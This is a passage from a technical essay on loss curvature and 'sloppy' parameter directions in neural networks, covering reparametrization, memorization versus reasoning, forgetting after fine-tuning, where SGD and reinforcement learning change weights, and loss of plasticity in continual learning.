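Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its loss is θ², so the second derivative is 2. If we store the parameter as ψ = 3θ, the same loss becomes ψ²/9 and the second derivative falls to 2/9. The parameter now looks one-ninth as sensitive, but the model makes the same predictions. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) use this example in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* to show that sensitivity depends on units, as described earlier.

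Neural networks allow something similar without any change of units. In the earlier example of a weight w and a scale factor γ, the largest eigenvalue, γ² + w², is 2 when w and γ are both 1. When w is 10 and γ is 0.1, their product is still 1, so the network computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is 100.01. The curvature along w alone falls from 1 to 0.01, and the curvature along γ alone rises from 1 to 100.

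*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that if any curvature at a minimum of a ReLU network is above zero, rescaling the layers can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing any output. In a network with several layers, rescaling can do the same to many eigenvalues at once. The number of non-zero eigenvalues left out is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

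Dinh's team criticized the claim that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) supports that criticism with synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalized perfectly. The consequences for forgetting are milder. When the units change, eigenvalues that are exactly zero at a minimum stay zero, and no others become zero. The predicted rise in loss from an actual change to the model also stays the same. Moving θ from 0 to 0.1 means moving ψ from 0 to 0.3, and the formula ½ d′Hd gives a rise of 0.01 either way.

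The objection therefore applies to calling a direction sloppy, and to any method that ranks directions by eigenvalue and protects the top thousand, because rescaling the parameters could change which thousand it protects. Rescaling also affects training. With the same step size, a gradient descent step on ψ changes the model a ninth as much as a step on θ.

#### Stating the measure of distance

Kristiadi and colleagues address the problem of units by writing the measure of distance as a matrix G and using the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H instead of those of H. For θ, the ordinary squared distance corresponds to G = 1, so G⁻¹H = 2. A step of 3 in ψ is the same change as a step of 1 in θ, so G for ψ is 1/9, and G⁻¹H = 9 × 2/9 = 2 again. The same correction works for any smooth, reversible change of parameters.

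Kristiadi and colleagues leave aside symmetries such as the rescaling of w and γ, which moves the network to a different point instead of renaming the same one. Under ordinary distance, the largest eigenvalue at w = 10 and γ = 0.1 is still 100.01. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) handles this case by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, this gives 1 × 1² = 1 along w before the rescaling and 0.01 × 10² = 1 after it. This amounts to measuring relative changes, as the survey of 17 biological models did by taking logarithms.

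Another option is to compare the model's outputs, rather than its weights, before and after a change. Dinh and colleagues point out that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, does not depend on how we parametrize the model. For small changes, using KL divergence is the same as using the Fisher matrix F as the measure of distance.

If G = F, and the model fits perfectly so that H = F, then G⁻¹H has an eigenvalue of 1 in every direction that affects the outputs, so no sloppy directions are left. Sloppiness is a mismatch between how far the weights move and how much the predictions change, so it disappears when we measure distance in weights by the change in predictions. For forgetting, the mismatch is useful only if the distance in weights reflects how training moves them.

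Kristiadi and colleagues note that F is also not a valid measure of distance in large networks, because some weight changes have zero length. Programmers usually add a small constant to fix this, but the resulting distance no longer exactly measures the change in predictions.

### Small effects over many directions

Suppose a model has a billion directions with an eigenvalue of 0.000001, and training moves the weights by 0.01 along each of them. The loss rises by

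½ × 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01² = 0.05

A single stiff direction with an eigenvalue of 100 adds 0.005 for a step of the same size. The sloppy directions together add ten times as much, although each one alone adds almost nothing.

The weights can move less along each direction when they move along many at once. If the loss may rise by at most 0.005, they can move by 100 along one of these sloppy directions while everything else stays fixed. If they move along all billion directions and each contributes equally to the rise in loss, they can move by only about 0.003 along each.

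This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the sloppy directions, because a billion perpendicular steps of 0.01 add up to a total distance of about 316. If the total distance were only 0.01, the loss would rise by 0.00000000005. Avoiding the stiff direction therefore still helps, unless it makes the change much longer. With these eigenvalues, a change in a sloppy direction has to be 10,000 times as long as one in the stiff direction to raise the loss equally.

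For a change in a random direction, the expected rise in loss is half the squared distance times the average eigenvalue, so it matters how much of the total curvature lies in the bulk. If we extend a power law like the one in the tail of Meterez's language-model spectrum to a billion directions, an exponent of 1 puts about a third of the total curvature in the stiffest thousand directions. With an exponent of 0.65, as in the tail of the full Hessian, the stiffest thousand hold less than 1%. These figures are extrapolations and leave out the separate head of large eigenvalues, but they show that protecting a few stiff directions can leave most of the total curvature unprotected.

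Repeated training can also move the weights too far along a sloppy direction. Ten rounds that each move them by 0.01 the same way raise the loss a hundred times as much as one round, because the rise depends on the square of the total movement. If each round moves them forward or backward at random, the expected rise is only ten times as large as after one round. A limit on the movement in each round would not distinguish these two cases.

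### Directions that matter for rare inputs

The Hessian of a loss averages the curvature over all the inputs in a data set, so a direction can be sloppy on average and still matter a lot for a few of them. Suppose the curvature along some direction is 100 for one input in a million and zero for all the others. The average is 0.0001, the same as for the sloppy direction in the earlier two-weight example. Moving the weights by 0.3 along this direction raises the average loss by only 0.0000045, but it raises the loss on the rare input by 4.5, which lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.01.

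Averaging can also hide slopes. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual inputs cancel but need not be zero. If moving along a direction raises the loss on half of the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest, the average stays flat. Such a direction still counts as sensitive under the Fisher matrix, because the predictions change for both halves.

#### Separating recitation from reasoning

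*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) suggests that this happens on a large scale in language models. Earlier work had found that the loss is sharply curved around examples that a model has memorized, since small changes to the weights disrupt an exact memory. The paper argues that averaging over many examples dilutes this curvature, because each memorized example is sensitive to its own combination of weights. Mechanisms that many inputs share are sensitive to the same combinations every time, so their curvature remains high.

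To test this, the team needed the curvature of each weight matrix W. They used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which builds the Fisher matrix for one layer from two much smaller matrices:

- A, the average of aa′, where a is the list of signals entering the layer;
- G, the average of gg′, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. (This G is unrelated to the measure of distance above.)

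If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uv′ is a direction in the space of the layer's weights. Its approximate curvature is λμ, so the direction is stiff if the inputs often contain the pattern v and the loss responds strongly to the output pattern u.

They then wrote W as a sum of these directions, each with its own coefficient, and ranked them by curvature. Starting from the stiffest, they kept directions until these accounted for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the remaining coefficients to zero. For example, if a layer has four directions with curvatures of 50, 5, 1 and 0.1, a target of 60% keeps only the first, which holds 89% of the total.

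The main experiments used OLMo-2, a family of language models, because its training text is public, which let the team find passages the models had memorized. The team estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two weight matrices in each of three neighbouring layers and kept 60% of the curvature.

In one layer of the unedited model, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while the other text activated the stiffest tenth 26% more strongly. Deleting the flat directions had very uneven effects.

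| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorized historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects in a description | 62.4% | 39.6% |
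| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

The edited model nearly stopped reciting memorized text and got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but it kept most of its logical reasoning. In one mathematics problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on selected logic tasks, though its score on a task about following navigation instructions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

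The model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. The team ranked the types of fact by an indirect measure of their frequency in training text, taken from an earlier OLMo model, so the relation to frequency is approximate.

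This is strong evidence against treating a direction as unused because its average curvature is low. Merullo and colleagues leave open what the flat directions contain. The model's poor arithmetic could mean that it had memorized particular sums, or that it calculates with a precise mechanism that few inputs use. The curvature estimates also treat each weight matrix separately, which can be a poor approximation, and they are least reliable for the smallest eigenvalues.

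Deleting so many components is also a much larger change than a small step along one of them. The edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. This is a rise of about 0.18 in the average loss per token, so the deletion made predictions noticeably worse even on average. A smaller change along the same directions might have preserved more of the facts and arithmetic.

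The result did not depend entirely on curvature. When the team instead removed weak singular directions from the weight matrices, exact recitation of training text fell to 3.0% and exact recitation of quotations fell to 17.5%. Weak singular directions are often used as a stand-in for sloppy ones, and in this experiment they also held memorized material.

Losing memorized material sometimes improves a model. The team trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters after giving 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. Deleting flat directions cut its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. But *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that memorizing unusual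 examples can also help a model handle rare groups of inputs, and curvature can't be used to tell these useful exceptions from mistakes in the data.

### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

Despite these objections, the direction of a weight change does seem to affect how much a model forgets. The most direct evidence comes from *MIXSD* (2026), which tested ways of teaching new facts and arithmetic rules to three Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It measured forgetting as the average drop in score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

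Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a fixed answer word for word, even if the model would have phrased it differently. A method called MixSD uses the original model to help write the training text. For each token, it randomly chooses between the predictions of two copies of the model, one that was given the new fact and one that was not. The resulting text contains the fact but stays closer to what the model would normally write. MixSD does not measure or restrict the direction of the weight changes.

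The study then compared the curvature along each weight change d with the average curvature of all n directions:

R = (d′Fd / squared length of d) / (sum of the eigenvalues of F / n)

A random direction would give an R of 1 on average. R is higher when the change favours sensitive directions and lower when it avoids them. Across 40 to 45 saved versions of each model, R correlated with forgetting much better than the squared distance did.

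| Model size | Correlation of R with forgetting | Correlation of squared distance with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 billion | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.82 accounts for about two thirds of the variation in forgetting, and a correlation of 0.56 or 0.57 accounts for about a third. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts moved the weights less than any other method but caused the most forgetting. The table below compares it with MixSD and with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the predictions of a copy that has been given the facts.

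| Method | Squared distance | R | Squared distance × R | Drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 0.99 | 28 | 39.4 |
| Self-distillation | 346.5 | 0.81 | 281 | 22.0 |
| MixSD, choosing each copy half the time | 68.5 | 0.65 | 45 | 5.1 |

These figures support the idea that direction matters, but they fit the quadratic formula badly. The formula predicts that loss rises in proportion to the squared distance times R, so self-distillation should have done ten times as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning, but it did less. In the smallest model, self-distillation on the same facts had an R of only 0.49, so its weight changes strongly favoured insensitive directions. This was not enough to protect the model, which lost 51.5 of its original 56.5 points after moving about 20 times as far in squared distance as under ordinary fine-tuning.

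Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The study used only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, so it missed combinations of weights. Benchmark scores also differ from loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smallest model's errors on a general-knowledge test contained irrelevant invented names. Nearly all the rest were short stock answers without any reasoning. The model may have kept more of its knowledge than its scores reflect but become less likely to use it.

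The correlations also do not prove that sensitive directions cause forgetting. The methods used different training texts, and the original model assigned extremely low probability to more than a quarter of the tokens in the ordinary fact-training texts. Such text could produce both a high R and more forgetting. The 979 examples used to estimate F came from the same five benchmarks that measured forgetting, so the study tested a favourable case in which the developer knows exactly which abilities to preserve.

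#### Comparing outputs instead of weights

If the main problem is that curvature describes large weight changes poorly, comparing the model's outputs before and after training should predict forgetting better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this with a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Weight changes scaled by the Fisher matrix accounted for 58%, and the sum of absolute weight changes for 34%.

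Shenfeld's team also changed the training labels directly. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the team could choose the correct labels that kept the network's predictions closest to its original ones. Training on these labels caused the least forgetting of any method they tried. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, though the task was very simple.

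In language models, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation across its own models, methods and data sets, with a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Outputs on the new task are also just a proxy for outputs on the old ones, so a model could keep its predictions on the new task close to the original model's and still lose a rare ability that the new task doesn't require.

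### Conditions for calling a direction free

A change to the weights is unconditionally free only if it leaves the output the same for every input, as the exact rescalings of a ReLU network do, but such a change cannot teach the network anything. To be useful as well as free, a direction must change the outputs on new inputs while leaving those on old inputs nearly unchanged, so any claim that a direction is free must specify the old inputs.

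One way to do this is to divide the behaviour worth preserving into groups of inputs and set a limit for each. If e_k is the largest acceptable rise in loss for group k, then a change d is acceptable when

g_k′d + ½ d′H_k d ≤ e_k for every group k

Here g_k and H_k are the gradient and Hessian for that group alone. The gradient term is necessary because a group's gradient can be non-zero even when the average gradient is zero. d must be the total change from the original model, across all directions and rounds of training, so that many small effects cannot add up unnoticed. Changing the units of the weights does not affect the result, because both terms depend on d and not on which directions we call sloppy.

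The separate limits also protect rare inputs. In the earlier example, the average curvature of 0.0001 allows a move of 10 for a rise in loss of 0.005. If the one input in a million forms its own group, with a curvature of 100 and a slope of zero, the same limit allows a move of only 0.01. Both figures assume that the curvature stays constant throughout the move, which is less likely for longer moves.

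In practice, developers cannot list every ability of a large model, and rare abilities hardly appear in a sample. A type of input that accounts for one token in a million would supply about 20 of the 20 million tokens that Merullo's team used to estimate curvature. It would probably be missing from a sample of 979 benchmark questions.

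## Whether new learning fits into insensitive directions

Because a new task has its own loss, a change that is harmless for the old task may still teach the model nothing. In the earlier example with two weights, let x and y be their movements from the trained values along the stiff and sloppy directions. The old loss rises by

½(100x² + 0.0001y²)

Two new tasks could make very different demands on this model.

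| New loss | Change that learns the task fully | Resulting rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| ½(y − 1)² | Raise y by 1 | 0.00005 |
| ½(x − 1)² | Raise x by 1 | 50 |

The model can learn the first new task by moving along the sloppy direction, y, with almost no increase in the old loss. Moving y does not help with the second new task, so a model restricted to that direction would not learn it, though it would forget almost nothing of the old task. If the old loss may rise by 0.005, x can move by only 0.01, which lowers the second task's loss from 0.5 to 0.49. The old task's Hessian is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which case we are in.

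Most experiments on which parameter directions networks learn along use a single task and measure both curvature and progress on the same loss. They can show whether a network is able to learn along low-curvature directions, but not whether this would preserve its performance on another task.

### Where training lowers the loss

Early evidence suggested that networks learn in their stiff directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, split the gradient of image classifiers into a part in the dominant subspace and a part in the bulk subspace. The dominant subspace is spanned by the k directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes, and the bulk subspace contains the remaining directions. Soon after training began, almost all the gradient lay in the dominant subspace, which then changed little. A small gradient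 step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, so they argued that a step along the dominant part alone should lower it almost as much as a step along the whole gradient.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by removing one part of each training step. They trained small networks on digits, photographs and sentences using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, they restricted all further steps to either the dominant subspace or the other one, recomputing both at every step.

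With only the dominant part of each step, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With only the bulk part, the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training, even though this restriction removed most of each step. The networks still had plenty to learn when the restriction began. The one trained on photographs classified only about 53% of its training images correctly at that point.

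#### How noise hides the useful direction

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss of ½(1000x² + y²). Half of the batches add 100xy to this loss and the other half subtract it, so only the average over batches equals the true loss. With a step size of 0.0001, each step shrinks x by 10% on average but y by only 0.01%, so x soon gets close to zero while y takes thousands of steps to improve noticeably.

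Random differences between batches keep pushing x away from zero. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. But x adds only 0.05 to the loss, while y adds 0.125. Training along x alone keeps correcting errors that later batches reintroduce, and it leaves y at 0.5.

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives how small the step size must be for a step in each subspace to lower the expected loss. In this example, a step along x from the same point lowers it only if the step size is below about 0.00008, so the actual step size of 0.0001 raises it slightly.

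The full networks behaved the same way. When Song and colleagues switched from random batches to the whole training set, the gradient quickly left the dominant subspace, and it returned when they switched back. The weights followed nearly the same path under both methods, so the direction of the gradient at a single step was a poor guide to where the weights were heading.

#### Speed and stability

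The result also holds when several machines train copies of a network separately and average them from time to time. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), training stalled or diverged when updates were restricted to the dominant subspace, the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Training with updates restricted to the remaining directions, called the bulk, closely matched ordinary training.

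The bulk part of each step produces most of the decrease in loss, so enlarging it might speed up training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BSFA* on a small language classifier with 2 million weights. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling the whole step made it diverge. Changing the size of the dominant part hardly affected the speed, though making it larger caused more sudden jumps in the loss.

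They then halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part for two image classifiers. The classifiers needed only 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, to reach the test accuracy they usually reach in 200. For language models with 72 million and 134 million weights, they used a version of the method that needs less computation because it estimates the dominant directions from recent updates instead of computing Hessian eigenvectors. Training was about twice as fast as with AdamW, a standard algorithm.

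Removing the dominant part is riskier. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) found that bulk-only training often reached a lower training loss than SGD, but the largest eigenvalues kept growing and training often diverged at larger step sizes. The dominant steps seem to limit the curvature. Giving the dominant part relatively more weight produced the highest test accuracies.

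Steps in the dominant subspace were also useful briefly at the start of training. When Zakarin and Singh restricted a network's updates to that subspace after 30 steps, the network kept improving until about step 50. A network that begins a new task may therefore need some movement along stiff directions before it can learn mainly through the bulk.

These experiments do not show how flat the useful directions are. For a ten-class network, the bulk includes the eleventh-stiffest direction as well as all the nearly flat ones. The results show that most learning happens outside the ten stiffest directions, but the network could still rely on the next few hundred.

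### A different meaning of "bulk"

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that training in the bulk fails. This seems to be the opposite result, but the paper uses "bulk" for a different set of directions, based on the training Jacobian instead of the Hessian. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights. Its singular values show whether training magnifies a small shift in the initial weights, shrinks it or leaves it unchanged.

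If the loss is quadratic, gradient descent multiplies a shift along an eigenvector by e^(−λt). A flat direction has λ = 0, so the shift doesn't change and the singular value is 1. Belrose and Scherlis call the directions with singular values very close to 1 the bulk. Their network, which classified small images of digits, had 4,810 weights and about 3,000 bulk directions.

| Study | What the bulk contains | Training only in the bulk | Training only outside it |
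|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | All directions except the stiffest 2 or 10, recomputed at every step | Works about as well as usual | Stalls |
| Belrose and Scherlis | Directions in which training preserves a shift in the initial weights, fixed in advance | Fails | Works about as well as usual |

The two results are compatible because they define the bulk differently. In a ten-class network with 4,810 weights, Song's team would count 4,800 dimensions as bulk. These could include nearly all of the roughly 1,800 dimensions that lie outside the other bulk and were enough for normal training. Such a network can therefore learn mainly in directions that are neither among the ten stiffest nor almost perfectly flat.

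Belrose and Scherlis could train within their bulk only after widening it to about 4,000 dimensions, which added many directions that training does change. But about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks a shift were enough to learn the task.

The flattest directions therefore look poorly suited to learning more of the same kind of data, but they may be better suited to new kinds. Shifting the trained weights along a bulk direction barely changed predictions for ordinary digits, but it changed predictions for random noise images about as much as other shifts did. The difference between directions also largely disappeared for digits with inverted colours. A task with unfamiliar inputs might therefore be able to use directions that are useless for the original task, although the experiment did not train the network on such a task.

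The bulk also depended much more on the images than on their labels. It stayed similar when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the labels but almost vanished when they trained on random noise instead of images. This fits the earlier explanation that weights can seem unimportant because the inputs they multiply hardly vary.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Comparing a large language model's weights before and after fine-tuning provides a different kind of evidence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes answers that pass more likely.

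In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released models trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. For two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, both trained on mathematics, the figures were 18.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 68.3% with reinforcement learning.

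#### The role of number precision

Many of the "unchanged" weights probably received updates too small to store. The models use bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 1.5 has to move by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. For a weight near 0.01, a change of about 0.00003 is enough.

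When Zhu and colleagues increased the step size, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld's team, who found that it mostly disappears when the model stores its weights at higher precision. The percentages therefore show that reinforcement learning makes many very small changes, not that it leaves most of the network alone.

Rounding only partly explains which weights changed. Zhu's team compared five versions of one model, trained by reinforcement learning with different data or algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The original model therefore had some influence on which weights changed, though the runs still differed greatly.

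#### Principal weights

The team next tested whether the changes avoided the layers' principal directions. They rebuilt each weight matrix from its leading singular vectors and labeled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often.

Rounding could produce part of this pattern, because a change too small to alter a large weight can still alter a small one. In a separate check, the leading singular vectors rotated much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, and the singular values stayed almost the same. But a small enough change barely rotates these vectors whatever its direction, so this comparison does not fully separate the direction of a change from its size.

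The team used principal weights because measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation. Their results therefore show that reinforcement learning mostly avoids certain large components of the weight matrices. This supports a claim about sloppy directions only to the extent that those components are a good proxy for stiff directions.

#### The rotation test

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the original weights determine where changes occur by rearranging two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs. They applied a rotation that mixes the signals in one weight matrix and reversed the mixing in the next matrix. In one of the layers, they also reordered the attention heads, parallel units that combine information from different words. After reinforcement learning, the weights that changed in those two layers overlapped with those that changed in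 an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in the other layers.

The test shows that the pattern of changes depends on how the original weights are arranged, but not that low curvature causes the pattern. Suppose that training changes the first of two weights by 1 and leaves the second alone. If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the equivalent change moves both by about 0.71. After a rotation, training could therefore change the model's behaviour in exactly the same way by changing different individual weights.

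#### Freezing part of the model

The team's freezing experiment gives more direct evidence about which weights are useful. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with some of its weights frozen. When they trained only the top half of the principal weights, the model's outputs moved away from the original more slowly than under any other restriction, and its accuracy suffered. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the course of full training and reached similar accuracy.

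The principal weights were therefore not necessary for this kind of learning. The experiment did not show whether changing the other weights would leave old abilities intact, and the 70% of weights that the team trained is far more than a few sloppy directions.

### Principal directions of the update

*Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. It found that principal directions account for most of the new ability gained through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model guides each token. The study compared this method with reinforcement learning. It split the total change in each weight matrix into singular components and added only some of these back to the original model.

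The leading 10% of components, rescaled to a common size, recovered more than 95% of the trained model's reasoning performance under either method. The weakest components added much less. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the leading 10% raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, while the weakest 50% raised it to about 30%.

These are components of the update, ΔW, but Zhu and colleagues defined principal weights from the original matrix, W. A small example shows how the two can differ.

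| Direction | Strength in W | Strength in ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The update's principal direction is B, not the original matrix's principal direction, A. Keeping only the leading component of the update would preserve almost all of the change, which would lie almost entirely in a weak direction of the original matrix. Reinforcement learning can therefore concentrate its changes in a few directions while avoiding the model's principal ones.

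Cai's team did not enlarge the weakest components of an update before testing them, so the small effect of those components partly reflects how little training had moved the model along them. In the models tested, the leading 1% of components held between 78% and 95% of the update's size. The experiment shows which parts of a finished update mattered, but not what the model could have learned if training had been restricted to the other directions from the start.

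### When there is too little curvature

Low curvature helps protect an old task, but gradient descent needs some curvature to make progress on a new one. Networks that train on one task after another often lose plasticity and end each new task with a higher error than the one before, even though the tasks are equally difficult. The simulated brain circuit with silent and saturated neurons described earlier had a related problem.

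#### Fewer curved directions

In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) linked this decline to the Hessian. At the start of each new task, they estimated the Hessian's effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total curvature. The effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity and stayed roughly constant when they kept it.

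Other explanations for the decline in learning each failed at least one test. In one experiment, networks repeatedly learned new random labels for the same 1,280 images of digits. A network with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals instead of removing them, learned less and less while its weight updates grew larger, so shrinking updates could not explain the decline. A network with a different nonlinear function kept learning well even though the number of independent patterns in its internal activity fell.

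The team estimated the Hessian's rank with the empirical Fisher matrix, the shortcut that Kunstner and colleagues criticized. On a network small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed, the estimate was accurate for the first few tasks and less accurate later, but it still followed the overall trend. The main evidence is also correlational. Larger networks kept their plasticity for longer but eventually lost it too.

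#### Learning within a limited number of steps

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why missing curvature can stop learning. They study a simplified network whose outputs depend linearly on the weights in training. As in the linear models of Mao's team, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. After K steps, the share of the error that remains is

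(1 − ηλ)^K

With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a direction with eigenvalue 1 retains about 0.004% of its error, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 retains 90%. Removing 99% of the error in 1,000 steps requires an eigenvalue of at least 0.46. If most of the new task's error lies along directions with smaller eigenvalues, the network cannot learn the task in that many steps.

Larger steps help, but gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 100, the limit is 0.02. At that step size, an error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 would need about 500,000 steps to shrink by 63%. Methods such as BSFA partly avoid this limit by taking larger steps along the flatter directions than along the stiff ones.

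These eigenvalues describe the new task's curvature, so they do not rule out learning along directions that are flat for the old task. In the first example of this section, the curvature along y is 0.0001 for the old loss and 1 for the new loss, so the model can easily learn the new task along y with little effect on the old one. Learning the new task along a direction becomes difficult when earlier training has flattened that direction for both tasks.

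Prakash's team saw such a collapse in a network that learned to distinguish a new pair of image categories in each task. Its Hessian had many clearly positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but only a few isolated ones by task 300. In another benchmark, each task shuffles the pixels of digit images in a new way. The team proved that shuffling alone does not change the eigenvalues in an infinitely wide network, and they therefore attribute the collapse to what the network learned on earlier tasks.

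#### Keeping the curvature

Both teams tried to preserve plasticity by adding penalties to the loss. Lewandowski and colleagues penalized changes in the distribution of each layer's weights. If two weights in a layer start at 1 and 2 and later swap values, the distribution is the same and the penalty is zero. A penalty on each weight's movement would discourage the swap. Their method preserved plasticity and the Hessian's rank, and on the harder benchmarks it had lower error than the alternatives they tested.

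Prakash and colleagues combined a penalty on large weights with a reward for internal activity that varies along many independent patterns. The combination preserved plasticity in all four of their benchmarks, three with images and one with a simulated walking robot. The penalty alone worked in most of them, but the reward alone failed in all four. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the weights small, which affects more than the curvature.

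These benchmarks show that a network can continue learning if it keeps its curvature. They score each network only on its current task, so they don't measure how much it forgets of earlier tasks.

### Which changes in activity harm earlier tasks

Measuring old and new tasks together is a more direct test of whether a network can learn new tasks while protecting old ones. *Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) did this by studying the activity of a network's last hidden layer. Each task had its own output layer, or readout, and the readout for an old task stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned new tasks.

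As in the simulated brain circuit, changes in the activity of different nodes can cancel out at the readout. Anthes and colleagues describe such changes as movement in the readout's null space, and changes that affect the output as movement in its range. A readout with ten outputs has a range of at most ten dimensions, so in a layer with hundreds of nodes, most dimensions of activity are in the null space.

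One test of the idea used a small linear network with 11 hidden nodes, which learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. If R is the old readout's weight matrix and the hidden layer's weights change by D, the old outputs for an input x change by RDx. Keeping every column of D in the null space of R makes RDx zero for every input. The five old outputs depend on at most five of the 11 dimensions of hidden activity, which leaves at least six for the new task.

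When learning was restricted to the null space, the network remembered the old digits about as well as if its hidden weights had been frozen, and it learned the new digits as well as an unrestricted network. Also restricting movement within the null space made the new digits harder to learn without improving memory of the old ones. Because the experiment controlled how the weights could change rather than just measuring a correlation, it shows that remembering the old digits and learning the new ones did not compete in this network.

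The result was similar but less perfect in deeper, nonlinear networks. Anthes and colleagues estimated the important directions in every layer from gradients of the old task's loss, and removed those directions from each new update. The network kept almost all of its old performance and learned the new task only slightly less well. The method needed the old data, and the team had to repeat the estimate often as the weights changed.

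They also measured how existing methods for preventing forgetting affect activity. Two methods that penalize changes to important weights restricted movement in both the range and the null space of the readout, so they limited new learning more than necessary. Two methods that keep examples from old tasks allowed more movement in both, even at high levels of protection. One likely reason is that the old examples do not use every part of the range, so some changes there are harmless too.

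The separate readouts make this a favourable case, because each new readout can use activity that has no effect on the old ones. A language model, however, uses the same output layer for every task, so a change in activity that has no effect on that layer's scores cannot improve performance on a new task. The model therefore has to change its activity differently for new inputs than for old ones, which becomes harder the more closely they resemble each other.

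## Methods that steer weight changes away from sensitive directions

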